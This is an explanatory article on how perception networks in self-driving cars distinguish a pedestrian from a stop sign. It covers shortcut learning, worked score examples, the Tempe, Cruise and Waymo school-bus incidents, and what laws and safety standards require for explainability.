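# Explainability requirements for perception in self-driving cars: how a network tells a pedestrian from a stop sign

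## How a perception network separates a pedestrian from a stop sign

A perception network is the neural network in a self-driving car that turns data from cameras, lidar (a laser range-finder) or radar into a list of objects, each with a position and a category, such as pedestrian or stop sign. Engineers train the network on labelled examples instead of writing the rule that separates the categories themselves. Training adjusts the network's weights, the many numbers that determine how an input becomes an output, until the outputs mostly match the labels. The resulting rule is spread across the weights, so engineers cannot simply read it from them. An explainability requirement obliges developers to find out what the network uses to tell one category from another and to support their answer with evidence.

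### From the camera to the steering

Most developers divide the driving task among modules. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sequence as sensing, perception, planning, control and actuation, with planning also using predictions of what other road users will do. Engineers can inspect what passes from one module to the next, but a mistake in an early module can cause errors in later ones. *Explainability of deep vision-based autonomous driving systems* (Zablocki, Ben-Younes and colleagues, 2021) lists this among several drawbacks.

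A camera image enters the perception network as a grid of pixel values. The first and largest part, the backbone, computes general image features from these values. Its early layers typically respond to edges and patches of colour, and later ones to larger arrangements such as a wheel or a face. The activation of a unit in one of these layers is its value for a given image. Some backbones are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over the image, and others are transformers, which relate distant parts of the image to each other. *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025), a survey of detectors for autonomous vehicles, also describes hybrids of the two.

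The detection head, the last few layers of the network, turns the features into boxes and class scores. A class score is the number the network computes for one category and one object. In *Butter* (2025), a detector for driving scenes, a part called the neck sits between the backbone and four heads, which produce the labels, scores and boxes. Detectors differ in when they classify objects. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) explains that a two-stage detector such as Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that may contain an object of any kind and then classifies each region, while a one-stage detector such as YOLO computes boxes and class scores together.

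Either way, the head produces far more boxes than there are objects, because several boxes cover the same person. Non-maximum suppression removes the duplicates. In the classical version, which *Generalizing Monocular 3D Object Detection* (2025) gives as an algorithm, the software keeps the box with the highest score, measures how much every other box overlaps it, and sets the score of any box with too much overlap to zero. It then moves to the highest-scoring box that remains and repeats the step until none are left. Overlap is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. A softer variant lowers the scores of overlapping boxes instead of deleting them. *Learned Non-Maximum Suppression for 3D Object Detection* (2026) replaces the fixed procedure with a second small network that adjusts each box's score based on the other boxes, so an explanation of the detection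 head alone would miss that adjustment.

Sensor fusion combines data from the cameras, lidar and radar. Some systems merge the features inside one network, and others merge finished lists of objects. The cars that recorded the research dataset *Argoverse 2* (2023) carried seven cameras in a ring and two forward-facing stereo cameras, all recording at 20 frames a second. They also carried two lidars, which ran at ten sweeps a second. A tracker then links the detections over time, so that a woman who walks behind a van and reappears remains the same object, with her earlier history attached.

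The prediction module receives these tracks and estimates where each object will go. *Argoverse 2* provides 250,000 scenarios for training such modules. Each scenario contains a map and, ten times a second, every object's category, location and heading, but no sensor data. A predictor trained on such data has no image to check, so if perception has labeled a person as a sign, the predictor must use that label. Finally, a planner chooses the car's path, and a controller converts the path into steering, throttle and brake.

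### What the labels contain

Labelled examples are the only definition of a category that the network receives. People do write definitions. *Argoverse* (2019), the predecessor of the dataset above, defines a pedestrian as a person who is not driving or riding in or on a vehicle, and the team behind *Mixed Signals* (2025) gave its annotators a document with instructions and category definitions. But those texts are for the annotators. What reaches the network is a box and a number. In py123d's *Waymo Open Dataset*, a documentation page for software that reads Waymo's research data, a pedestrian is 2 and a sign is 3. (The 3 covers every kind of sign, so a system that learned from these boxes would need a further step to tell a stop sign from a parking notice.)

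The training labels are numbers, such as 2 for a pedestrian and 3 for a stop sign, and contain no information about legs or the ability to walk. The network can use any pattern that tends to appear in images labeled 2 and not in those labeled 3. If most pedestrians in the training images stand on crosswalks, painted stripes predict the label quite well. The stripes are then a shortcut, a cue that predicts the category in the training data but does not define it, since a person on a road without stripes is still a pedestrian.

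To change what a network counts as a stop sign, engineers have to change its training examples. *Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign* recounts a talk by Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, who pointed out that stop signs are often waved by construction workers or hang off school buses. To handle signs half hidden by leaves, his team trained a model to find them, sent it to customers' cars to collect similar images, and got back tens of thousands of new training examples.

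Labels can record relations between objects as well as categories. The automotive standards body ASAM describes this kind of annotation, using a pedestrian and a bicycle as its example. "This person holds this sign" would be a similar relation. A detector trained only on boxes and categories is not given this information.

### Why the category matters to the car

A stop sign stays in place and marks a traffic rule, while a pedestrian may step into the road. The car therefore needs different forecasts and plans for each, even when it stops for both.

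*Towards Full Automated Drive in Urban Environments* (2017) describes a demonstration, on a test site in California, of an automated car with a simple planner. At a stop sign, the car stopped, estimated the time to collision with cross-traffic, and drove on once it computed that the turn was safe. When a pedestrian entered the road, it stopped until the pedestrian had left. It steered around traffic pylons, which its lidar software classed as neither pedestrian nor vehicle. A planner of this design would probably not drive straight into a person whom perception had mislabelled as a fixed object, but it might well stop, find no cross-traffic, and then pass the person as closely as it would pass a pylon.

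Forecasts of pedestrians' movements also leave less room for error. With a simple baseline method, *Argoverse 2* reports a final position error of 1.31 metres for pedestrians and 5.87 metres for vehicles, counting the best of six guesses. It attributes the gap to pedestrians' slower speed and warns that a small error about a pedestrian can be more critical than a large one about a car. A collision in Santa Monica in January 2026 shows how little time a car may have to react. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that a Waymo robotaxi hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near her school. The company says the car braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6 before it hit her. She had minor injuries.

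Software can check a camera's detection of a fixed stop sign against a map. The maps in Waymo's open dataset, for example, include stop signs and crosswalks. Maps cannot list pedestrians or the signs they carry, so software cannot check those detections in the same way.

### The crossing guard

A school crossing guard stands in the road holding up a stop paddle, a small octagonal stop sign on a handle. The guard is a pedestrian under the *Argoverse* definition, and the paddle is a stop sign that drivers have to obey, so a correct description needs both labels.

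*Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law* (2021) reports a British road test in which a BMW 740Li recognised fixed stop signs but missed the one held by a school crossing guard. In almost half of the instances, the car's display showed the guard as a small stationary vehicle. This was a driver-assistance system from several years ago, and the handheld sign may have had little to do with the car mistaking the guard for a vehicle. In the same test, the BMW never identified an ordinary pedestrian correctly and mistook 30% of them for small vehicles.

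A car can also label what it sees correctly and still behave wrongly. In November 2026 Waymo issued a recall over how its cars handle intersections where an officer directs traffic by hand (The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*). The recall covered all 4,488 of the company's driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, describes the collision behind it. A robotaxi recognised an officer's signal to stop and stopped. Crossing vehicles then hid the officer from its sensors, and the car drove on without permission and hit another vehicle. The system had perceived the signal correctly but did not retain the instruction once the officer was out of view.

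An earlier Waymo recall concerned a stop sign mounted on a vehicle. Waymo told NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that cars that were stopping or had stopped for a school bus set off again while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. Waymo traced this to a new method for predicting the behaviour of other road users, which led the system to compute that it was blocking the bus. Most of the violations the regulator is now investigating happened after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy, so the diagnosis may have been incomplete. Even so, an engineer who saw only a car driving past a stop arm and concluded that perception had missed the arm would have investigated the wrong module.

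### The score difference

For a single box, the last step of many detection heads is simple enough to do by hand. Let h be the list of activations that reach the final layer for that box. For each category the layer holds a list of weights w and one further number b, the bias. It multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the products and adds the bias. Subtracting the stop-sign score from the pedestrian score gives the score difference:

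score difference = (w_ped − w_stop)·h + (b_ped − b_stop)

The dot stands for multiplying item by item and summing. A positive result puts pedestrian ahead, a negative one stop sign.

Suppose one box covers both the guard and the paddle, and h has three entries that happen to match concepts people have names for. The numbers here are invented, and both biases are zero.

| Feature (invented values) | Activation h | Pedestrian weight | Stop-sign weight | Contribution to the difference |
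|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body parts | 0.6 | 2.0 | −1.0 | +1.8 |
| Red octagon | 0.8 | −0.5 | 3.0 | −2.8 |
| Crosswalk stripes | 0.9 | 1.5 | 0.5 | +0.9 |

The pedestrian score is 1.2 − 0.4 + 1.35 = 2.15. The stop-sign score is −0.6 + 2.4 + 0.45 = 2.25. The difference is −0.10, and stop sign wins narrowly. The last column shows how: the octagon outweighs the body, and the stripes, which are no part of the guard, push towards pedestrian by half as much as the body does. (A later section takes the crosswalk away.)

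The margin is so thin that a small change in the image can change the label. If the guard tilts the paddle and the octagon activation falls from 0.80 to 0.77, the difference becomes +0.005 and the top label changes to pedestrian. On a real road, the label might flip from one frame to the next. This instability can help engineers find problems. Tesla's team knew it had a problem with half-hidden stop signs partly because the boxes around them flickered.

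The formula is exact wherever the final layer is linear, but it covers only that layer and doesn't explain how the backbone produced h. A real h has hundreds of entries, most of them unnamed. The example assumes that the second entry means "red octagon", but in practice working out what the entries mean is most of the work.

### Two labels or one

The output sent to the rest of the car depends on how the designers convert the scores into values between 0 and 1. One option is to treat each category as a separate yes-or-no question, using the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), to convert each score s independently. The guard's 2.15 becomes 0.896 and the 2.25 becomes 0.905. Both exceed a threshold of 0.5, so the box carries both labels.

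The softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides by the sum, so the category probabilities add up to 1. With only these two categories, the guard gets 8.58/(8.58 + 9.49) = 0.475 for pedestrian and 0.525 for stop sign. Only stop sign passes the threshold, so the network labels the guard a stop sign. The network computed the same features and scores in both designs, but the softmax design cannot label the guard as both a pedestrian and a stop sign.

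Softmax also discards how strong the evidence was. If both scores dropped by 4, to −1.85 and −1.75, softmax would still return 0.475 and 0.525, while the sigmoid values would fall to about 0.14 and 0.15. Real softmax heads usually include a background category for such cases. An engineer who wants to know why one label beat the other can therefore learn more from the scores before conversion, where each feature's contribution adds up.

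Even with sigmoid outputs, later software can still discard a label. Plenty of detection code keeps only the highest-scoring category for each box, so it would keep a label scored 0.905 and drop one scored 0.896. Duplicate removal can also discard a label if it compares boxes across categories, because a pedestrian box and a stop-sign box in the same place then count as duplicates. If it runs separately for each category, it keeps both. Other steps don't favor one label over the other. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that YOLO multiplies each class probability by the confidence that the box contains an object and fits it well. Both categories of one box get the same factor, so their order stays the same, though the factor can push both below the threshold.

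The detector could also avoid the conflict by drawing two boxes, a tall one for the guard and a small one for the paddle. Suppose, for illustration, that the guard's box is 0.8 by 1.9 metres and the paddle's box is 0.45 by 0.45 metres and lies entirely inside it. The overlap measure is 0.20/1.52, or about 0.13, which is far below a typical threshold of 0.5, so the detector keeps both boxes. Whether the head produces the second box again depends on the training data, and on whether annotators boxed hand-held signs separately.

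### What counts as an explanation

Zablocki and colleagues adopt an earlier definition of an explanation as a description, in terms a human can interpret, of how a decision-maker reached a particular conclusion from particular inputs. An explanation should answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing a factor would have changed the outcome, and why two similar cases came out differently. All three can be answered for the invented guard. The main factors were the octagon, at −2.8, and then the body, at +1.8. A drop of 0.03 in the octagon activation would have changed the outcome. Two consecutive frames came out differently because the paddle tilted between them.

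An explanation can satisfy its audience and still be wrong. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation identifies what produced the output. Suppose an engineer says that the network labelled the guard a stop sign because the guard stood still. This explanation is unfaithful because none of the three features measures motion, though it sounds reasonable because signs do stand still. Zablocki and colleagues, who call this property fidelity, warn that explanations built after training are not guaranteed to have it, and that their makers may end up optimising them to persuade users. An explanation must also be useful, since a printout of every weight and activation would be perfectly faithful but would help no one.

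### Driving models that output no category

Some newer systems have no classification score to explain. An end-to-end driving model uses one network to turn sensor data into a path or into steering and throttle commands, and it need not produce a list of objects on the way. The training data can differ too. Waymo describes its End-to-End Driving Dataset as camera images with routing instructions, while its Perception Dataset comes with labels. Ullrich and colleagues found that modular designs were still predominant in early 2026. They argue that a single all-AI network worsens concerns about safety and explainability because it removes the checks between modules.

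Vision-language-action models, which the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes as coupling perception with reasoning and natural language, often produce text alongside the driving action. *DriveFoundry* (2026) gives an example from a residential crossing with a stop marking on the road. The text consists of a list of key factors, a few sentences of reasoning, and a decision to keep the lane and "STOP FOR STATIC CONSTRAINTS". It includes no scores for pedestrians or stop signs. The closest it comes to a category is the word "static", and it is hard to say what word should replace it for a guard who is momentarily standing still. *MiMo-Embodied* (2025), a model for both robots and cars, uses category words. When asked whether a scene contains another pedestrian like the first, it describes the camera views and reports where it finds people. However,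 it uses the word "pedestrian" in response to a question about pedestrians, which does not establish that the same distinction governs how the model drives.

The written reasoning may faithfully explain why the car braked. But the survey lists aligning symbolic reasoning with continuous control as one of the field's unsolved problems, so a developer cannot assume that the sentence about the stop marking made the car brake.

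For such models, engineers have to look for the difference elsewhere, in the activations or in the model's behaviour. They can examine the activations with, for instance, a probe, a small classifier that tests whether a layer holds the information. To test behaviour, they can show the same model a fixed stop sign and then a crossing guard with a stop paddle in simulation, and record when the car sets off again. If it goes after a short stop at the sign but waits until the guard has left the road, the model separates the two somewhere. Engineers would need further tests to find out which cue it uses, the paddle's height above the ground or the person underneath it.

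## Why good test results do not show what the network relies on

Developers usually test a perception network on labelled images that they kept out of its training, and count the mistakes. This measures how often the network is wrong, but does not show which cues it used when it was right. A network can score well with a rule that fails when the scene changes.

Take a test set with 10,000 pedestrians. All the figures in this example are invented.

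| Where the pedestrian is | Pedestrians | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near a crosswalk | 9,500 | 95 | 1% |
| Away from a crosswalk | 500 | 100 | 20% |
| All | 10,000 | 195 | 1.95% |

The network in the table misses one in five people who are away from a crosswalk, but its overall miss rate is only 1.95 percent because those people make up just a twentieth of the test set. Another network could get the same overall score by missing 185 people near crosswalks and 10 away from them, which is about 2 percent of each group. On a street where half the pedestrians cross away from a crosswalk, the first network would miss 10.5 percent of pedestrians and the second still about 2 percent.

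Splitting the results by group exposes the weakness only if somebody recorded where each pedestrian stood and the group is large enough. Crossing guards are rare in driving data. If a test set contains 30 of them and the network finds every one, the true miss rate for guards could still be almost 10 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

Even a large gap between groups does not show what caused it. Suppose that 380 of the pedestrians near crosswalks and 400 of those away from them appear in night images, and that the network misses a quarter of each night group and nobody by day. It then misses 95 people near crosswalks and 100 away from them, the same numbers as in the table, but the stripes make no difference. The gap arises because the network has trouble in the dark and most of the people away from crosswalks appear in night images. An engineer who looked only at the table would probably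 have attributed the gap to the crosswalk.

### How a shortcut survives testing

Test images usually come from the same cars, cities and seasons as the training images, so a shortcut that works in training tends to work in the test too. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a toy network that sorts pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but it failed when the researchers moved the shapes to other corners, because it had learned positions rather than shapes. More tests with the original arrangement would not have exposed this.

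A network trained to detect pneumonia in X-rays did well on scans from the hospitals that had supplied its training data but much worse on scans from elsewhere. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token that staff placed in the picture, and this helped it predict pneumonia because the disease was more common at some hospitals than others.

A network can recognize one object in a street scene partly from the objects around it. Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2019), in *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, tested for this by removing one object from a photograph, filling the gap, and measuring how the network's output changed for the remaining objects. They did this for image classification and for segmentation, in which a network assigns a category to every pixel. The segmentation of sidewalks depended heavily on whether there were cars in the picture. The sidewalk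 itself was the same before and after the edit, so a drop in its score is fairly direct evidence that the network was using the cars, although a poorly filled gap can also disturb the network's output. An ordinary accuracy test on street photographs would have given little sign of this dependence, because parked cars and sidewalks usually appear together.

Detectors also respond to an object's surroundings. In *The Elephant in the Room* (2018), Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos pasted an object from one photograph into another and moved it around. Small shifts changed how detectors labelled the pasted object, and sometimes how they labelled objects elsewhere in the picture.

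Context can be a legitimate clue for a network. A sidewalk makes it more likely that a blurred upright shape is a person, and human drivers use the same clue. But a network that depends on context misses a clearly visible person when the crosswalk stripes are missing. Both kinds of network are equally accurate on typical scenes, so engineers have to vary the context to find out which kind they have.

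A network can also rely on the wrong property of the object itself. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2019) combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin, and asked people and networks to name the object. Of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, about 96 percent of people's matched the shape, compared with 22 percent for ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. When the researchers trained the same architecture on images with altered textures, its share of shape answers rose to 81 percent, so the preference for texture came largely from the training images.

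These results come from older image classifiers, and their interpretation has since changed. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert and colleagues (2025) argue that a forced choice between conflicting cues doesn't measure how much a network depends on either. They suppressed shape, texture and colour one at a time and found that convolutional networks relied mostly on local shape, meaning small pieces of outline, although newer architectures and training methods changed the pattern considerably. A network that depends on local shape might respond strongly to the corners of the crossing guard's paddle and weakly to the figure of the person holding it. This is a guess, and engineers have to check it on the network they intend to deploy, because results for ResNet-50 can't show what a particular car's detector relies on.

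### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV controlled by Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never labelled her a pedestrian.

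| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None; not in the SUV's path |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar, as in all later rows) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating several times | Stationary and left lane, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the SUV's left |
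| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane |

The software's predicted paths depended on its labels. For each object, it combined the earlier positions it had recorded with a goal typical of the category. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for instance, got the goal of continuing along the lane. The software gave an object labelled "other" no goal and treated it as stationary. Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions. A single position contains no information about speed or direction, so after each new label the software treated a woman who was walking steadily across the road as stationary. If the label then lasted for a moment, the software applied the goal for that label and predicted that she would travel along the next lane.

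The software also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict from measured speed that such a person would cross, but only if it kept detecting her and labelling her a pedestrian. The forecast might have been right in at least two ways, through a steady pedestrian label or a record of her movement that survived the changes of label, but the system had neither.

At 3.9 seconds before impact, the SUV was about 243 feet from the point of collision and travelling at just under 45 miles an hour. Uber had capped automatic braking at 7 metres per second squared and its rate of increase at 5 metres per second cubed. Those limits imply a stopping distance of roughly 140 feet, not counting any delay in the system. A correct forecast at that moment would have left enough room to stop.

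By 1.2 seconds before impact, there was no longer enough time to avoid the collision within the software's braking limit, and the braking design made things worse. If avoiding a collision required harder braking than the limit allowed, the software delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the operator took over. Uber told NTSB investigators that it had added this delay because it was concerned that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, it would brake up to the limit only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually, so it never braked hard just to make an unavoidable impact less severe. In Tempe, the alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before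 impact, when the car was travelling at 39 miles an hour.

The design therefore depended on the operator, and the agency named her inattention as the probable cause. She was distracted by her phone, and had spent 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the centre console. The agency listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its poor oversight of operators and its failure to guard against their growing complacency as contributing factors. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. In its findings, the agency described the mislabelling as a limitation whose risk Uber had not managed adequately.

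Uber's road record before the crash would not have given much warning. Its test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. Between September 2016 and March 2018 the company recorded 37 other crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car. In the remaining four, one test car hit a bent bollard, another hit a parked car after the operator steered away from oncoming traffic, and passing pedestrians vandalised two stopped cars. None of the 37 involved a test car hitting a person crossing the road.

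### Written rules and learned ones

Popular accounts of the Tempe crash often reduce the explanation to one sentence. According to Smart Cities Dive, the car did not stop because it "wasn't programed to react to jaywalkers". The same article lists "pedestrian" among the labels that the system alternated between, but the actual labels were vehicle, bicycle and other. If "pedestrian" had been one of them, the classifier would at least sometimes have recognised the woman the car hit, and most of the blame would shift to the software that used the label.

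Engineers had written the rule about goals, the rule that dropped the earlier positions, the treatment of "other" objects as stationary and the one-second delay, so anyone with access to the code could read these rules and see what they would do. But where a system learns its categories from examples, reading the code does not show why it labels a woman with a bicycle a vehicle at one moment and a bicycle at another.

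The NTSB's account is ambiguous about why the system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. In one passage, the NTSB attributes this to her crossing where there was no crosswalk and writes that the design did not consider jaywalkers. In its description of the software, however, a crosswalk affects only the goal assigned to a pedestrian after classification. Both could be true if the classifier had also learned to use crosswalks as a cue, but the timeline records only the labels, not the evidence behind them. Darkness is another possible explanation, since it was night and she was visible on the forward camera's recording for only about the last two seconds. It is a weaker explanation for the lidar labels because lidar supplies its own light. The bicycle beside her may also have affected the labels, because it changed her outline and "bicycle" was a correct label for part of what the sensors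 recorded, much as "stop sign" is correct for part of a crossing guard holding a paddle.

Engineers could have distinguished between these explanations by replaying the recorded scene with a crosswalk added, then with the bicycle removed, and comparing the labels and predicted paths. If adding the crosswalk made the pedestrian label appear, the classifier had learned a shortcut. If it changed only the predicted path, the written rule was responsible.

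After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when the label changed, and to brake as hard as permitted even when braking could only lessen an impact. Neither change requires the classifier to recognise people better. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber also told investigators its new software would have identified Herzberg correctly and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This is the company's own claim about a scene it already knew, so it is weak evidence of how the software would handle the next unusual pedestrian.

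### The Cruise crash

In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Exponent, an engineering firm Cruise hired to find the technical cause, concluded that the robotaxi had accurately detected, classified and tracked both the pedestrian and the other car, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). The robotaxi would therefore have passed a test that scored only its labels before the impact.

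Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the robotaxi slowed slightly a fraction of a second before it hit the woman, who then dropped out of view of its lidar. The serious error came after the impact, when the system classified it as a side collision instead of a frontal one. For a frontal collision, it would have made an emergency stop where it was. Instead it tried to pull over to the kerb and dragged her about 20 feet at 7.7 miles an hour. Fox Business adds that the robotaxi also estimated its own location wrongly and did not detect that it was already in the lane next to the kerb.

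In this crash, the system misclassified the type of collision, an error that a pedestrian-detection test does not cover. Koopman (2024), who examined the crash using the published investigation, notes that Exponent's 86-page analysis is redacted. The public findings show how the system classified the collision and what it did next, but not whether the mistake came from a learned classifier or a hand-written rule.

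### Driverless cars and school buses

When a US school bus stops for children, a stop arm swings out from its side. Like a crossing guard's paddle, it is a stop sign that appears in an unusual place and applies only briefly. When a driverless car passes an extended stop arm, it therefore looks like the car failed to recognize the sign.

On 22 September 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta approached a stopped school bus from a side street. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and went past the extended stop arm on the other side. When NHTSA opened its investigation, it noted in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that Waymo's system had passed 100 million miles in July and was adding about two million a week. Given that mileage, NHTSA considered it highly likely that similar incidents had happened before.

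Total mileage is a poor measure of how well the cars handle school buses, because it does not show how many stopped buses they met. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo for that number for every vehicle. With it, investigators can calculate a violation rate for these encounters alone, as the invented table does for people away from crosswalks. In response to criticism of the incidents, a Waymo spokesperson told The Independent that the company's cars have 12 times fewer crashes with injuries to pedestrians than human benchmarks. Even if that is right, it is an average over all the company's driving, and a car can pass a stop arm many times without injuring anyone.

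In its recall report to NHTSA, Waymo blamed the new prediction method, not the recognition of the bus or its stop arm. The features that keep its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles were older, and had not caused the problem before the release of 20 August 2025 changed the predictions. The fault therefore came from combining these features with the new prediction method, and testing either alone could easily have missed it. Waymo knew of 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November. It wrote that it had successfully validated its correction before sending it to all affected cars between 5 and 17 November.

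The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident in Austin, Texas, two months later. On 12 January, a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus with flashing lights and two extended stop arms. The car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five vehicles with human drivers also passed it.

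The car may have asked because the perception network was unsure about the lights, or because the designers had it ask in every such situation. The published account does not give the network's scores, so the reason is unclear. The account does establish that a person gave the wrong answer and the car then moved. It is unknown whether the car would have stayed put without that answer. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause, and it has since added an incident of 25 March to the same investigation, according to Audacy.

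In November 2026 NHTSA opened a further inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that Waymo says it has improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and has received no citations since March. That is some evidence of improvement, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a car gets a citation only if somebody records the violation and acts on it.

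None of these documents identifies a perception fault as the cause. But Waymo told The Independent that it had worked with the Austin school district to collect data on the buses' light patterns, which suggests that it wanted to examine at least how its cars recognise the lights. NHTSA has asked Waymo for its method of detecting and classifying stopped school buses, and for a brief explanation of the system's decision in each incident. Where video, planned paths and predicted movements do not make the car's behaviour clear, Waymo must also supply views of the perception, planning or other elements that influenced the decision.

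## Writing an explainability requirement that can be checked

After incidents involving Waymo's cars and school buses, NHTSA asked the company to explain the cars' decisions. A developer can answer such a request only if the car stored the right data and somebody decided beforehand what would count as an explanation. An explainability requirement is a written record of that decision. It must be specific enough for a tester to determine whether the network meets it. "The network shall be explainable" is too vague to test because it doesn't specify anything to measure.

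### What the law requires

Few laws go into such detail. In *2.8 Explainability*, guidance for the car industry hosted by the University of York, Omeiza and Kunze consider the existing rules on explaining automated decisions too general for self-driving cars. They cite a British consultation in which the National Physical Laboratory recommended that investigators be able to query an automated system after an incident, and that cars store key data from before, during and after an accident. The consultation paper added little about how to follow this advice.

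The EU's AI Act is binding, but it applies to cars only indirectly. A car model needs type approval, a certificate from an authority, before it goes on sale. Article 2(2) of the Act exempts AI systems in type-approved vehicles from most of its direct duties for high-risk systems. Instead, the Act amends the EU's vehicle regulations so that the European Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it adopts further rules for vehicles. Those requirements include record-keeping, human oversight and information for users. The Act itself therefore does not directly require a carmaker to explain why a network labelled a crossing guard a stop sign.

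The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) writes vehicle rules that many countries apply as law. Its Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, requires a recorder that stores events such as activation, requests for the driver to take over and emergency manoeuvres, but does not require it to store class scores. The regulation also applies only to roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists, so it does not cover school crossings. UNECE members have since negotiated a broader regulation on automated driving systems. It is based on the manufacturer's safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

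### What the standards require

Standards are voluntary unless a law or a contract makes them binding. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a failed chip or a coding error. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even when every part works as designed, such as when a network cannot recognise a person against a low sun. If a network mistakes a crossing guard for a stop sign, the error usually falls under ISO 21448, because nothing in the network has broken.

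*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) describes a driver-assistance function that could wrongly offer hands-off driving on a road beside a motorway. Under ISO 26262, which rates hazards by severity, exposure and controllability, this hazard received the lowest rating, "quality management", which adds no special safety requirements. Under ISO 21448, the same severity and controllability called for further assessment of the remaining risk. A team that exempts its perception software from analysis because of the ISO 26262 rating would miss the hazard.

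ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends both standards to AI. It applies to series production road vehicles, excluding mopeds. Clause 6.7 describes a chain of cause and effect. A triggering condition, meaning something in the driving scene, sets off a fault or weakness in the AI system, the system makes an error, and the error spreads until the car behaves dangerously. For the crossing guard, the chain might run as follows:

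1. A person stands behind a raised paddle.
2. The network gives the octagon too much weight.
3. It reports only a stop sign.
4. The planner expects the guard to stay still.

Clause 13.3 of ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) requires developers to look for the faults, weaknesses and errors in such chains. Annex D treats explainability as a safety-related property, according to *Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues, 2026). But the specification marks that annex as informative, so developers can conform without following its guidance. According to the specification's introduction, AI varies too much and changes too fast for detailed requirements, so each project builds its own safety argument.

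*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) works through such an argument for a camera network that finds stop signs. The network must detect a sign on the car's planned path in 95 percent of the frames where the sign is within 80 metres, and must place it within 1.2 metres of its true position. A third requirement limits false detections. Hawkins combines the three into one score, mean average precision, which must be at least 0.90 across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, light, obscuration and damage to the sign.

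The 95 percent requirement does not cover what the network uses to recognise a sign. If one stop sign in a hundred is a hand-held paddle, a network that misses every paddle could still comfortably meet the requirement.

The specification does have provisions that can support a requirement about evidence. One of the mandatory provisions that Hawkins lists is that verification must give confidence that the system has no unintended properties, and a crosswalk shortcut is surely such a property. Developers may also derive a safety requirement from a possible root cause of a weakness, and every test case needs pass/fail criteria.

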